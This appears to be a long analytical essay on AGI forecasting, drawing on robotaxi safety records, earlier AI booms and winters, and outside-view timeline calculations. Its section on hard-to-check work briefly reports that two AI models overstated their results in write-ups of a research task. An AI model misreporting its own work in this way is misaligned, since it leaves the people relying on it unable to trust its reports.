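In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at night. Federal investigators found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her at different moments as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each change erased the record of her earlier movement, so the software never predicted her path correctly. Its designers had not accounted for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. The employee assigned to watch the road was looking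 at a phone. Uber sold its self-driving unit in 2020.

Argo AI, which Ford and Volkswagen had backed with billions of dollars, closed in October 2022. Ford's chief executive said that profitable, fully autonomous vehicles at scale were still a long way off.

GM's subsidiary Cruise lasted longer. In October 2023 a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, NBC Bay Area reported. The robotaxi hit her and stopped. Its software then misidentified the collision as a side impact and pulled the car over to the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet. California ordered Cruise's driverless cars off the road, and the company laid off almost a quarter of its staff. GM stopped funding its robotaxis in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion.

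No engineer would have put the Cruise accident on a list of situations to test. Each such situation is extremely unlikely, but so many are possible that a large fleet keeps encountering new ones.

### Why good average driving was not enough

Americans drive about 100 million miles for every road death. At 30 miles an hour, driving that far takes 3.3 million hours, or about 1,600 years of full-time work. Even a year of demonstration drives gives almost no information about failures that rare.

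Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, worked out how much driving would be enough. Suppose a car has a chance F of a fatal failure in each mile. Its chance of getting through n miles without one is (1 − F)^n. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below F, a tester needs so many clean miles that a car with rate F would have managed them only 5% of the time:

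**(1 − F)^n = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − F) ≈ 3 / F**

If F is one death per 100 million miles, 3 / F is 300 million miles. Kalra and Paddock used the 2013 rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and got 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance, and Google had 55 cars at the time.

That is the easiest case, and if one person dies during the test, the requirement rises to about 470 million miles. Even a safe car could fail. A car exactly as safe as a human driver has a 5% chance of driving 300 million miles without a death, and one ten times safer has a 74% chance. Kalra and Paddock calculated that measuring the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles of driving, during which about 96 people would die.

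The rarity of dangerous mistakes slows improvement as well as testing. Suppose a car makes a dangerous mistake every 1,000 miles. A fleet that drives 100,000 miles a week gives its engineers 100 mistakes a week to study. Once they have cut the rate to one in a million miles, the same fleet produces one mistake every ten weeks. The early gains therefore come quickly, and a forecaster who assumes that pace will continue will be too optimistic.

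Developers can test safety in simulation as well as on the road. Waymo's researchers simulated fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced each driver in turn with their software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. In a mailing-list discussion, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a researcher argues that Kalra and Paddock's approach is unrealistic because it ignores everything known about a car except its mileage. Developers take extensive precautions when they build a car, so the better question is how much the driving adds to the confidence people already had. The researcher still thinks developers make strong safety claims on far too little evidence. Even a favourable calculation assumes that nothing important changes between past and future driving, but developers keep updating the software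 and moving to new cities.

### Robotaxis in late 2026

By October 2026 Waymo was operating in 15 American cities and giving more than 500,000 paid rides a week, according to 虎嗅网's *Robotaxi，光会“开车”还不够* (2026), a Chinese business report. The report puts the fleet at about 3,000 cars in one passage and more than 4,000 in another. Bloomberg's city figures, cited in Herger's *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat* (2026), add up to at least 3,600 cars, a third of them in San Francisco.

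California's regulator counted 1,528,823 driverless Waymo rides in September. But Hubbard (2026) notes in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that the cars drive nearly half of their miles without a passenger.

Its rivals are smaller or publish less:

- *Pony.ai*, a Chinese company, had 2,768 robotaxis at the end of September, DoNews' *小马智行Q3 Robotaxi收入同比增165.4%，加速扩大海内外城市覆盖与车队规模* reports. Its service area in Guangzhou exceeds 1,000 square kilometres. Robotaxis bring in about 40% of its revenue, and the company as a whole still loses money, according to EconoTimes' *Pony.ai Robotaxi Revenue Grows 165.4%, Outpacing Overall Sales* (2026).
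- *Baidu*, the Chinese search company, has taken its Apollo Go robotaxis abroad. Leggett (2026), in *Uber launches Baidu’s fully driverless Apollo Go in Dubai*, reports that Uber customers there can now ride in them.
- *Tesla* had registered 319 of its purpose-built Cybercabs in Texas by early October. In November, Musk promised that owners could add their private Teslas to the robotaxi service the following month. 钛媒体's *私家车接入特斯拉Robotaxi，下个月能自己挣钱* wonders whether this is another promise he will postpone.

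These services still account for a tiny share of driving. In March Waymo said its driverless cars were traveling over 4 million miles a week, or about 200 million a year. Americans drive roughly 3 trillion miles a year, so Waymo accounts for about one mile in 14,000.

### Are the cars safer than people?

Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It compares its crashes, whoever was at fault, with those that average drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. Its published percentages imply these numbers:

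| Crashes | Expected from human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Someone seriously injured or killed | 58 | 3 |
| An airbag opened in any vehicle | 437 | 80 |
| Anyone injured | 1,024 | 183 |

The improvement varies by type of crash. Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, while human drivers would have had about 404. For rear-end crashes, the figures were 88 and 169. The smaller improvement there is plausible if the driver behind is at fault in many of these crashes, because the car in front can't always avoid being hit.

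Comparing a robotaxi company's crash rate with the national number of crashes per mile makes robotaxis look almost twice as dangerous as they are. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then collide, the national rate is one crash in 200 miles, but a company that runs one of the cars can only count one crash in 100 miles. Raw totals can mislead too, because they can rise even as driving gets safer. Enrico (2026) explains in *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled as its fleet grew, while its crash rate per mile fell.

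The best independent check is the insurers' study, which used crash reports that companies had filed with the federal government from 2021 to 2024. It counted only crashes that an ordinary person would probably have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these in about 50 million miles, 68% fewer per mile than human drivers. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin, where there was little data, Waymo's rate was 4% higher. The exact reduction is uncertain because the researchers had to judge which crashes people would have reported. But injury crashes are harder to overlook, and Waymo's rate of those was 81% lower than that of human drivers, close to the company's own figure of 82%.

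Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) also point out that the cars use only urban roads that Waymo has already mapped. Waymo's comparison excludes motorways, and the cities where it operates get hardly any snow. The human benchmark also includes drunk and distracted drivers. Alcohol was involved in 41% of fatal crashes in the figures that Kalra and Paddock used. Removing all those deaths from the benchmark without changing the mileage would lower the human rate to 0.64 deaths per 100 million miles, and a car would then need about 470 million miles without a death to show that it was better.

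Waymo says it has not driven enough to compare deaths separately. Its total is close to 300 million miles, but the simple calculation requires that no one die. In January 2025 a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, and one person was killed. It would be unfair to judge Waymo's driving by that crash, but leaving it out means also deciding who was at fault in every crash involving human drivers used for comparison.

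Waymo's cars are very probably safer than the average driver on the streets where they operate. No one can tell whether its rivals' cars are safer too, because those companies do not publish how many miles their cars drive without a human.

### What changed in the technology

The typical self-driving system of 2016 was a chain of separate programs. Neural networks identified objects in camera and laser data. Another program tracked the objects, another predicted where they would go, and a planner chose the car's path, largely by rules and scores that engineers had written. A mistake early in the chain affected every later program, as in the Uber crash, where a wrong label led to a wrong prediction. The planner also had the same weakness as an expert system, because engineers could write rules only for situations they foresaw.

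Newer systems learn much more of the chain from recorded driving. In an end-to-end system, one large network turns sensor data into a path or into steering and braking, so training can adjust every stage to improve the final result. Some developers start from models already trained on text and pictures, which may help a car deal with a hand-written sign or a police officer waving traffic through. 虎嗅网 reports that such methods are now so widespread that technical ability is becoming a requirement for entering the business and is no longer the only thing that can put one company ahead. Like other neural networks, these systems are harder to correct than a list of rules. Waymo still uses detailed maps, lasers and separate safety checks.

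Newer methods don't explain the whole recovery. Waymo's public driverless service began in 2020, before most of those methods were in use on the road, and its parent company Alphabet could afford to keep funding research after others gave up. Its cars can also get advice from a person at a remote centre in unusual situations. This is a sensible way to handle rare events, but a service that needs such help has automated slightly less than the whole of a driver's job.

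### The stall as evidence about forecasts

Argo AI closed five weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. A forecaster who had judged deep learning by self-driving cars in the autumn of 2022 would have missed the start of its greatest commercial success. Expert systems had no comparable later success, because customers found them too expensive to maintain and that problem affected nearly every use. Deep learning had many uses in which mistakes did little harm, and researchers kept improving it in other areas despite the stall in cars. This counts in favour of treating it as a new regime.

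The record of predictions is evidence for the opposite view. Brin forecast five years, but driverless service took eight years to reach one metropolitan area and fourteen to reach fifteen cities. If a current forecast of AGI in four years were off by the same factors, AGI would take 6 to 11 years. One technology is too little evidence for a general correction, but these forecasters were well informed, had a working method, falling error rates and plenty of money, and still got the date wrong.

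Extrapolating the growth of a successful product also failed. Waymo's rides rose from 10,000 a week in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, and eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out* suggested that weekly rides could reach a million by early 2026 if that rate continued. Rides had been doubling every five months, and at that pace would have reached about three million a week by October 2026, roughly six times the 500,000 or so that Waymo was reportedly giving.

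### Do AI agents need the same reliability?

Mistakes in most of the work that companies give to AI agents are easier to correct than mistakes in driving. A programmer can test an agent's code before using it and throw it away if it fails, whereas a car has seconds to act and cannot undo a collision. This is why companies could earn billions from language models that made mistakes that would keep a robotaxi off the road.

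The difference shrinks when agents act without anyone checking their work. To show with 95% confidence that an agent destroys a customer's data in fewer than 1 in 10,000 jobs, a developer needs about 30,000 jobs without such a failure. A developer can collect those far faster than a carmaker can collect 300 million miles. But office jobs vary more than miles do, and evidence gathered on one model applies less well to the next. Measurements of the length of task that agents complete 50% or 80% of the time do not show how often such rare failures occur.

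Copies of one system can also fail together. 虎嗅网 reports that large numbers of Waymo cars stopped and blocked traffic during a power cut in San Francisco, and again during Independence Day celebrations. Human drivers seldom all make the same mistake at once. A company that replaced a thousand employees with a thousand copies of one agent would run a similar risk.

AGI would also have to match people in jobs that require great care, so impressive average performance can make it look closer than it is. The strongest reply is that AI research can tolerate failure, because a bad experiment wastes computing time but rarely hurts anyone, and researchers can run it again. Agents too unreliable to fly an aircraft might therefore still speed up the research that makes later systems reliable. Self-driving cars offered no similar advantage, because a car that drives better does not help engineers design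 the next one.

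## Is today's AI broader than the demonstrations that misled people before?

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, left physics for AI in the early 1980s because the field's progress impressed him, but he later decided that this progress had misled him. For much of the deep learning boom, he has warned that others are making the same mistake. Whether he is right depends largely on the first two tests, which are whether AI gets better results on many tasks and whether it does so with one general method.

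### The case that nothing has changed

In *This Time Isn't Different*, Hanson recalls reading an article on AI in about 1983 by Douglas Lenat, who started the Cyc project the next year. Hanson left his doctorate at the University of Chicago for an AI job at Lockheed. By 1986 he had lost faith in academic AI, and he wrote a parable about it. A prospector finds a gold nugget in the hills, and the king pays experts to find more. They search a field that is easy to drive on, find nothing, and build demonstration hills stuffed with polished gold bars in view of the castle. The micro-worlds of the 1970s were rather like those demonstration hills. Hanson was still optimistic about the technology itself, and added that there really was gold in the original hills.

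Hanson has since concluded that booms in automation have come every few decades for centuries, each with loud predictions that machines will soon take everyone's jobs. Around 2014 the columnist David Brooks gave three reasons why this time was different: cheaper hardware, better algorithms and more data. Hanson correctly replied that all three had been true of most earlier booms. Computers became about 200 times faster between the Logic Theorist and 1964, backpropagation was a better algorithm, and IBM's speech researchers had 100 million words of text. A forecaster who wants to restart the clock has to show that these improvements now produce something they did not produce before.

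In *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, Hanson gave a median date for AGI of roughly 2150 and was "pretty sure" it would not arrive within thirty years. But GPT-3 was still news when he said this, so the forecast predates most of the evidence below. In a more recent interview, Info-Tech Research Group's *Robin Hanson*, he discusses his book about computer copies of human brains without giving a new date, but says he has come to fear that the future it describes will arrive later than he had hoped.

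Part of his case depends on how much the ability a machine needs varies from job to job. Suppose the hardest job requires a trillion times as much ability as the easiest, and each factor of ten in between covers a twelfth of all jobs. If machines become ten times better every five years, they take over another twelfth of jobs in that time and need sixty years to take over all of them. The share of jobs done by machines then grows slowly and steadily, even though their ability grows exponentially.

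The reasoning is sound, but the result depends on how fast machines improve. Time horizons that double every four months grow tenfold in about thirteen months, and at that rate twelve factors of ten take thirteen years. This is not a forecast, because a time horizon for software is weak evidence of ability at nursing or management. But if machines are now improving faster, displacement may not remain as steady as it was in the past.

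Hanson also suggested tracking how much people pay for AI compared with human work. He said this fraction had long been very low and was rising very slowly. It is still low but no longer rising slowly. By Epoch AI's figures, the annualised revenue of the leading AI developers grew almost fivefold in 2025.

Hanson's deepest objection, in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, is that intelligence is a collection of many tools, none of them fully general, and that most of the value lies in the more specific ones. If people had to build each tool separately, as they did with expert systems, AGI would probably take a very long time. But a single training process might produce thousands of narrow tools inside one network. AGI could then take less time than Hanson expects, even if he is right about what intelligence consists of.

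### Three ways for a boom to end

Senator, who wrote in the second half of 2025, compared language models with expert systems and proposed three possible endings for a boom:

- *Disillusionment* comes when the technology fails to meet inflated expectations. Funding dries up, companies end their trials and researchers avoid the term "AI". He thinks this happened to expert systems.
- *Realism* means that the boom deflates slowly as people learn what the technology can and cannot do, and use it as one part of larger systems.
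- *Explosion* means that the technology meets or exceeds expectations and transforms the world, as the internet did after the excitement of the late 1990s.

He hopes for realism and considers it far more likely than a threatening superintelligence or a disaster caused by careless deployment. He doesn't rule out that larger models will lead to AGI. The three endings can overlap. Expert systems disappointed their investors, but Oracle and other companies built rule processing into their databases, which is close to realism. An explosion can also happen without bringing AGI any closer, as it did with the internet.

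Senator also counted paper titles at the main American AI conference. One mentioned large language models in 2022, and 264 did in 2025. At the first such conference, in 1980, eight titles were about experts or expert systems. Researchers' attention moved quickly to large language models, but it had also moved to expert systems, so the shift is weak evidence that the new method is more general.

His account of what customers wanted is more useful. In the 1980s, Teknowledge and its competitors sold empty shells, but most buyers wanted systems that already contained knowledge of their trade, because getting that knowledge was the main expense. A language model comes with a lot of that knowledge, though companies still have to connect the model to their own records and check its work.

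### One kind of model, many subjects

The most striking results of 2026 are in mathematics. The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, amounts to a tight limit on how far the number of primes below any given number can stray from an approximation. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved it. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that the proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several checking programs.

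Alpöge did much of the thinking. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he began the search in an easier area of mathematics, then steered it towards one where he hoped to combine two ideas. He credits Claude with a crucial suggestion near the end, so the proof doesn't show that a model could have found it alone. But it was one of a series of results. In September, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. In October, its models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus (OpenAI, *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*).

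The same kind of model also writes software. The programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" in October 2025, as Wiblin recounts in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, but two months later he said he had never felt so far behind in his profession. The release of better agents, above all Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, made the difference. Many people had thought agents would first need some missing ability, such as learning continually from their work. Wiblin saw no progress on such abilities and thinks more computation and reinforcement learning simply made mistakes rarer, until handing over a well-specified task was quicker than doing it oneself.

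Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) compares the company's system, MAI-DxO, with generalist physicians. Both worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from a medical journal, the system was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians who could use reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%. Simulated patients are easier than real ones, and specialists would have done better on some of the hard cases. But this was still a broader test than MYCIN's best-known one, which covered only severe infections and used facts that other people had chosen to collect.

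*The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI systems now equal or beat the best human forecasters on conventional questions about world events, such as who will win an election. Nobody yet knows how well they do on less conventional questions. Most of the leading systems are specialised, but general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are only about six months behind. That gap roughly measures how much hand-work for a particular task still helps. MYCIN and XCON depended on such work entirely, since neither program could do anything without its own rules.

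Anyone can test how broad today's AI models are, and more than a billion people use them, many for tasks that no developer planned. In the 1960s, researchers mostly tested their programs on tasks they had picked themselves. Wide public use makes it much harder for a few polished demonstrations to mislead a forecaster, though people can still overrate a model that does well on the questions they happen to ask.

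Deep learning did not have this generality from the start. Seven years into the boom, Mind Matters (2019) quoted Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning pioneer, as saying that machines still "learn in a very narrow way". A system that could beat everyone at one video game could not play any other. People could use the method for almost any task, but they had to train a new network for each one, as with backpropagation in the 1980s. GPT-3, which could attempt many language tasks from a few examples or instructions, came out in 2020. So a forecaster who restarted the clock in 2012 could not have pointed to one broad system.

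### Work that is hard to check

The models are much less impressive at some kinds of research. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* that two leading models had failed to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated the results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method.

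Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan stress a wider version of this problem in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but see a "growing chasm" between verifiable tasks and open-ended ones. One reason is that reinforcement learning works best where a program can score the attempts. Coding suits it, as Wiblin notes, and also earns a lot of money, so AI companies have put more effort into coding than into any other skill.

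Other evidence fits this explanation. MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* (April 2026) cites findings that AI was still failing at more than 95% of remote freelance projects. The failure rate may have fallen with the newer models released since, but clients who want a finished product have stricter standards than most benchmarks. Knowledge of a particular workplace matters too. Wiblin points out that the people METR times are new to the code, and that someone who works with it every day might need only a tenth of the time METR records.

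AI may become very good at easily checked software work well before it can automate AI research. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts that by the end of 2026 AI will succeed half the time at software tasks that would take people years or even decades, provided the results are easy to check and the work needs few new ideas. Yet it puts the chance of fully automating AI research by the end of 2028 at just under 30%.

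This resembles the position in 1970. The successes of symbolic AI looked varied, but nearly all came from tasks with exact rules and few facts. A sceptic can now say that language models have had their greatest successes on tasks where answers are easy to check reliably, so proving another theorem is weak evidence that they can manage or teach. But the limit on symbolic AI was stricter. SHRDLU could do nothing outside its world of blocks, whereas a language model can write a usable letter, explain a contract or advise a manager without a scoring program, though usually less well than a good specialist. Ease of checking seems to determine where models can beat the best people, but they are competent at a much wider range of tasks.

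The division also isn't simply between routine work and new ideas, since nobody could have proved the Riemann hypothesis by routine work. Epoch AI's task had a measurable result too, because anyone can test whether a training method works. But each test requires training a model, whereas a computer can check a step in a proof at almost no cost. Perhaps the models need many cheap attempts. If so, they should improve at AI research as experiments get cheaper, but cheap experiments won't help much with work such as founding a company, where the result takes years to appear.

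### If AGI needs another method

Some researchers think language models cannot become AGI, however broad they are. According to Astral Codex Ten, Yann LeCun thinks AGI may come from deep learning but not from language models, and Gary Marcus thinks it will combine deep learning with something else. The blog accepts the objection but denies that it puts AGI far off. It uses Lindy's law to estimate a 25% chance of a breakthrough as big as the transformer within three years, and the same chance of one as big as deep learning within five.

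The new method would also take less time to exploit. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, mostly because developers had to build up computing power, which they now have. Backpropagation is an even better example, since 26 years passed before computers and data reached the scale that AlexNet used. Astral Codex Ten adds that companies have little reason to take a chance on unproven methods while larger language models keep improving. If the improvement stopped, they would try the many proposals that already exist, and progress might resume after a few months of confusion.

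Lindy's law carries little information because its forecasts are so wide. Anyone who applied it to backpropagation in 1995 would have expected the next comparable advance in 2004, with a 25% chance of it by 1998. AlexNet came in 2012, and the rule gave a wait that long about a one in three chance. AGI might also need two such advances in succession, which would take longer. And nobody knows whether the right method has already been proposed, since even the simple cures for vanishing gradients took researchers about twenty years to find.

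If language models stall as expert systems did, the stall would delay AGI by less than we would expect from the earlier AI winters, unless investors had also stopped paying for the computers. In 1990, researchers with a new method would have had small budgets and slow computers. Today they could immediately use it to train very large models in existing data centres.

### The winters that did not come

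Several people have used the earlier booms to predict the end of this one. In 2016 Hanson, in *This AI boom will also bust*, compared deep learning to an improvement that helps only the largest pipes. Such an improvement allows vivid demonstrations, but most of the value of pipes is in small ones. He had heard that most companies would gain more from simple statistics on clean data than from deep learning. He wrote that, to the extent that the boom rested on hopes of remaking the economy within two decades, it "must soon bust".

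Hanson's description was reasonable for 2016, and Bengio was still complaining about narrowness three years later. But Hanson wrongly assumed that the method would stay narrow. He also said that large new revenues across a wide range of uses would be evidence that things had changed, and some of that evidence has since appeared.

Piekniewski (2018), in *AI winter is well on its way*, expected problems to appear first in self-driving cars. He was largely right about the cars, but he also expected the problems to spread. In *AI winter addendum*, Piekniewski (2018) guessed that each death caused by a self-driving car would halve the number of venture capitalists likely to invest in AI. Popular Science's *Another AI winter could usher in a dark period for artificial intelligence* also cited the delays in self-driving cars as a reason for concern, and Self (2019), in *Artificial intelligence*,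 answered "probably yes" when asked whether the bubble was about to burst.

In *AI winter*, written five months after his first post, Piekniewski (2018) explicitly compared "software 2.0" to the Fifth Generation computers of the 1980s. Karpathy, then at Tesla, was promoting software 2.0, meaning programs that people train instead of writing. The Fifth Generation computers were supposed to program themselves from logical specifications, and Piekniewski was "pretty certain" that the new idea would share their fate. The two ideas sound alike, but he left out the most important difference, which is that people had to write the specifications for the Fifth Generation machines, while a neural network learns from examples that often exist already. He also mentioned that AI had not yet solved the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, and three days later he added that OpenAI had solved it.

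Even the historical pattern was a poor reason to expect a winter in 2018. All four earlier booms had ended, which by Laplace's rule gives a 5 in 6 chance that the next one will end too, but the rule doesn't predict when. The earlier booms lasted roughly 8 to 17 years, and deep learning was only six years old in 2018. It is now fourteen and has lasted longer than three of the four earlier booms.

Later warnings were no more accurate. *The Prospect of an AI Winter* (Grunewald, 2023) discusses a forecast by William Eden, who thought that AI was too unreliable, would not improve much and might not make enough money. Grunewald put the chance of a winter by 2030 at only 5%, defined as a fall of at least half in yearly global investment in AI. That could still happen, but Eden was wrong to expect little improvement. Fortune (2025) wrote in October of an "AI chill" that might pass or deepen, just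 before the new agents changed programmers' minds.

### Errors in both directions

Forecasters have recently tended to expect too little. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked predictions from the past 18 months, including his own. Epoch AI scored the predictions that 421 people made for the end of 2025. Half of those people expected machines to outdo human workers at every task by 2030, so they were hardly sceptics. The first four rows below come from Todd and the rest from Epoch AI:

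| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI solves a problem like the Millennium Prize problems (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | About 2054 | September 2026 |
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems (Todd) | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test (Todd) | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time (most forecasters) | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
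| Score on Cybench, a computer-security test | 62% | 82% |
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test | 88% | 81% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | 2% | 0.6% |

Todd found that the heads of AI companies were the main group to be too optimistic, and only slightly. Advances they expected in six months usually took six to eighteen. But 18 months is a short period for judging forecasts, and this one came just after progress had sped up, which favours the most optimistic forecasters. A similar review of forecasts for self-driving cars between 2016 and 2020 would have favoured the pessimists.

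The errors also differ by subject. Recent forecasts were mostly too low for test scores, mathematics and revenue. But in 2013 Carl Frey and Michael Osborne estimated that 47% of American employment was at risk from computers, perhaps within a decade or two, and that looks much too high so far. Thirteen years later, Todd sees no large effect on employment, as he and most other forecasters had expected. Hanson's prediction that machines would keep displacing workers slowly has therefore held up so far, though his prediction of a bust has not. AGI would have to do whole jobs, so a forecaster who extrapolates only from test scores is using the measure that makes AI look closest to AGI.

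## How much would a mistaken restart have misled a forecaster?

A mistaken restart distorts most forecasts only slightly by itself, but far more if the forecaster also decides that AGI has become easier to build. In 1985, the new start date alone would have raised a cautious forecast of the chance of AGI within twenty years from 5.7% to 6.2%, while both changes together would have raised it to 27%.

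### A forecast made in 1985

The outside-view formula gives the chance of AGI in the next k years as k/(N + n + k − 1), where n is the number of failed years so far and 1/N is the first-trial probability, here 1/300. At the end of 1985, a forecaster who counted from 1956 had seen 29 failed years, which gives a 20-year chance of 20/(300 + 29 + 19), or 5.7%. A forecaster who took expert systems for a new era and counted from 1980 had seen five failed years, which gives 20/324, or 6.2%.

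| First-trial probability | AGI by 2005, counting from 1956 | AGI by 2005, counting from 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace's rule) | 40% | 77% |
| 1/50 | 20% | 27% |
| 1/100 | 13.5% | 16% |
| 1/300 | 5.7% | 6.2% |

Davidson points out that failed years and a lower first-trial probability are interchangeable in this model. Someone who starts at 1/10 and sees ten failures has the same beliefs as someone who starts at 1/20 and has seen none. We can therefore measure both a restart and a change in the first-trial probability in years. Restarting in 1980 removes 24 failed years, and raising the first-trial probability from 1/300 to 1/50 has the same effect as removing 250.

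A forecaster who is unsure of the first-trial probability can make part of the second change without noticing. Suppose someone in 1956 thinks 1/10, 1/100 and 1/1000 are equally likely to be right. Each year without AGI counts most heavily against 1/10, because that value implied early success. By Davidson's calculation, 64 years of failure cut its weight from a third to about 7%. In 1985 its weight would have been 12%, and the forecast probability of AGI within the next twenty years would have been 10%. If the same person had restarted the count in 1980, the 1985 weight on 1/10 would have been 25% and the forecast 21%. The restart roughly doubles the forecast because it discards most of the evidence against the most optimistic value.

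A mistaken restart most misleads forecasters who don't set a first-trial probability. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule*, derive a rule that gives the same answer whether people count in months or years. After T years without success, the chance of success in the next t years is t/(T + t). Lindy's law, which Astral Codex Ten uses to forecast breakthroughs, has the same form. For a forecast made in a given year about a given period, the result depends only on the start date. In 1985, the rule gives a 41% chance of success in the next twenty years if the count starts in 1956 and 80% if it starts in 1980.

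Sevilla and Erdil warn that their rule does especially badly when there is good reason to expect a long wait and the observation period has been short. A restart creates this situation. Davidson gives the example of a new building that has stood for a month. By this reasoning, it will probably last about another month, though we know that most buildings last much longer.

The mistake also takes a long time to detect. AGI had not arrived by 2005, but a 27% forecast implied a 73% chance of that outcome. Someone who trusted the 27% and 5.7% forecasts equally in 1985 would still have given the mistaken 27% forecast a weight of 44% after twenty years without AGI.

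Examining the AI systems of the time would have helped sooner. Davidson suggests that if current systems are plainly too weak to become AGI within a few years, a forecaster should count those years as failures in advance. In 1984 Roger Schank was telling colleagues that they were nowhere near a solution, so a forecaster in 1985 could reasonably have ruled out AGI before 1990. That lowers the estimate from 27% to 22%.

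### The same calculation in 2026

For the ten years from the end of 2026 to the end of 2036, the formula gives:

| First-trial probability | Counting from 1956 | Counting from 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace's rule) | 12% | 40% |
| 1/50 | 7.8% | 14% |
| 1/100 | 5.6% | 8.1% |
| 1/300 | 2.6% | 3.1% |

These figures ignore all evidence about current systems, so the table is a starting point. A forecaster who thinks AI's recent results in mathematics bring AGI closer should end up with a higher number.

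But a forecaster can easily count the same progress twice. They might restart the clock because deep learning works so well, raise the first-trial probability for the same reason, and then adjust the result upward because current systems are impressive. Anyone who uses recent progress to choose the inputs has to leave most of it out of the later adjustment.

Refusing a justified restart can produce as large an error as accepting a mistaken one. If deep learning did open a new regime in 2012 and 1/50 is the right first-trial probability for it, a forecaster who keeps the 1956 start and 1/300 will say 2.6% instead of 14%, which is too low by a factor of about five. The 1985 forecaster who changed both the start date and the first-trial probability was too high by nearly the same factor, if the cautious figure was right.

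### The usual start date is also a restart

The 1956 Dartmouth workshop was itself the start of a boom. Digital computers had existed for about a decade by then, and Alan Turing had published his test for machine intelligence in 1950. Counting from the workshop ignores those years in favour of the launch of a promising new research programme, so anyone who objects to restarts on principle has to explain why this one is acceptable.

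A restart changes a forecast most while it is recent, which is also when there is the least evidence for it. In 1965, nine years after the 1956 start date, Laplace's rule gave a 49% chance of AGI in the next twenty years counting from 1945 and 67% counting from 1956. With a first-trial probability of 1/100, the two figures were 14% and 16%, and with 1/300 both were about 6%. The difference has since almost disappeared even under Laplace's rule, which now gives 11% and 12% for the next ten years.

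Davidson reasonably defends 1956 as the start date because he takes that date to be when serious AI research began. Hardly anyone was trying to build AGI before then, so there are few earlier failures to ignore. Starting in 2012 would discard the failures of the thousands of people who had already worked on AI, which requires claiming that they could not have succeeded. That claim is harder to check than whether people were trying, because nobody can be sure what success required without knowing how to build AGI.

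The two standards also lead to different start dates. 1956 is a good choice if the clock should start when people began trying to build AGI, but a poor one if it should start when success became possible, because the computers of the 1950s and 1960s were almost certainly too small. A forecaster who accepts 1956 because people were trying cannot cite it as a precedent for a restart based on what had become possible.

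### How far should earlier failures lower trust in a new restart?

Laplace's rule also works for whole booms. *J. B. S. Haldane’s Rule of Succession* (Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau, 2023) states it for any run of cases that have all been alike. A restart counts as a failure if the breakthrough behind it turned out not to have made AGI attainable. After two failures, the next candidate has a 1/4 chance of being genuine, and after four it has a 1/6 chance.

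The number of failures depends on how one divides the history. Garvey's essay in Technology's Stories follows a Japanese convention that counts the present boom as the third, which leaves two earlier failures. Counting the neural-network booms of 1958 and 1986 separately makes four. Brooks distinguished neural networks from expert systems in 1988, when he described neural networks as the new fashion that followed the collapse of expert systems. One could also argue that symbolic AI and expert systems failed for the same reason, because both required people to write the knowledge by hand. If those two count as one failure and the neural-network booms as none, the chance rises to 1/3.

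A forecaster can treat the neural-network booms as the early years of the present regime instead of as failed restarts. But every year since 1986, or even 1958, then counts as a failure to build AGI.

*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) argues that disputes over whether AGI would transform society are largely philosophical disagreements about the history of technology, not factual ones about the machines. The same seems true of disputes over past AI booms, since people who agree on every date and budget can still disagree about whether there were two failures or four.

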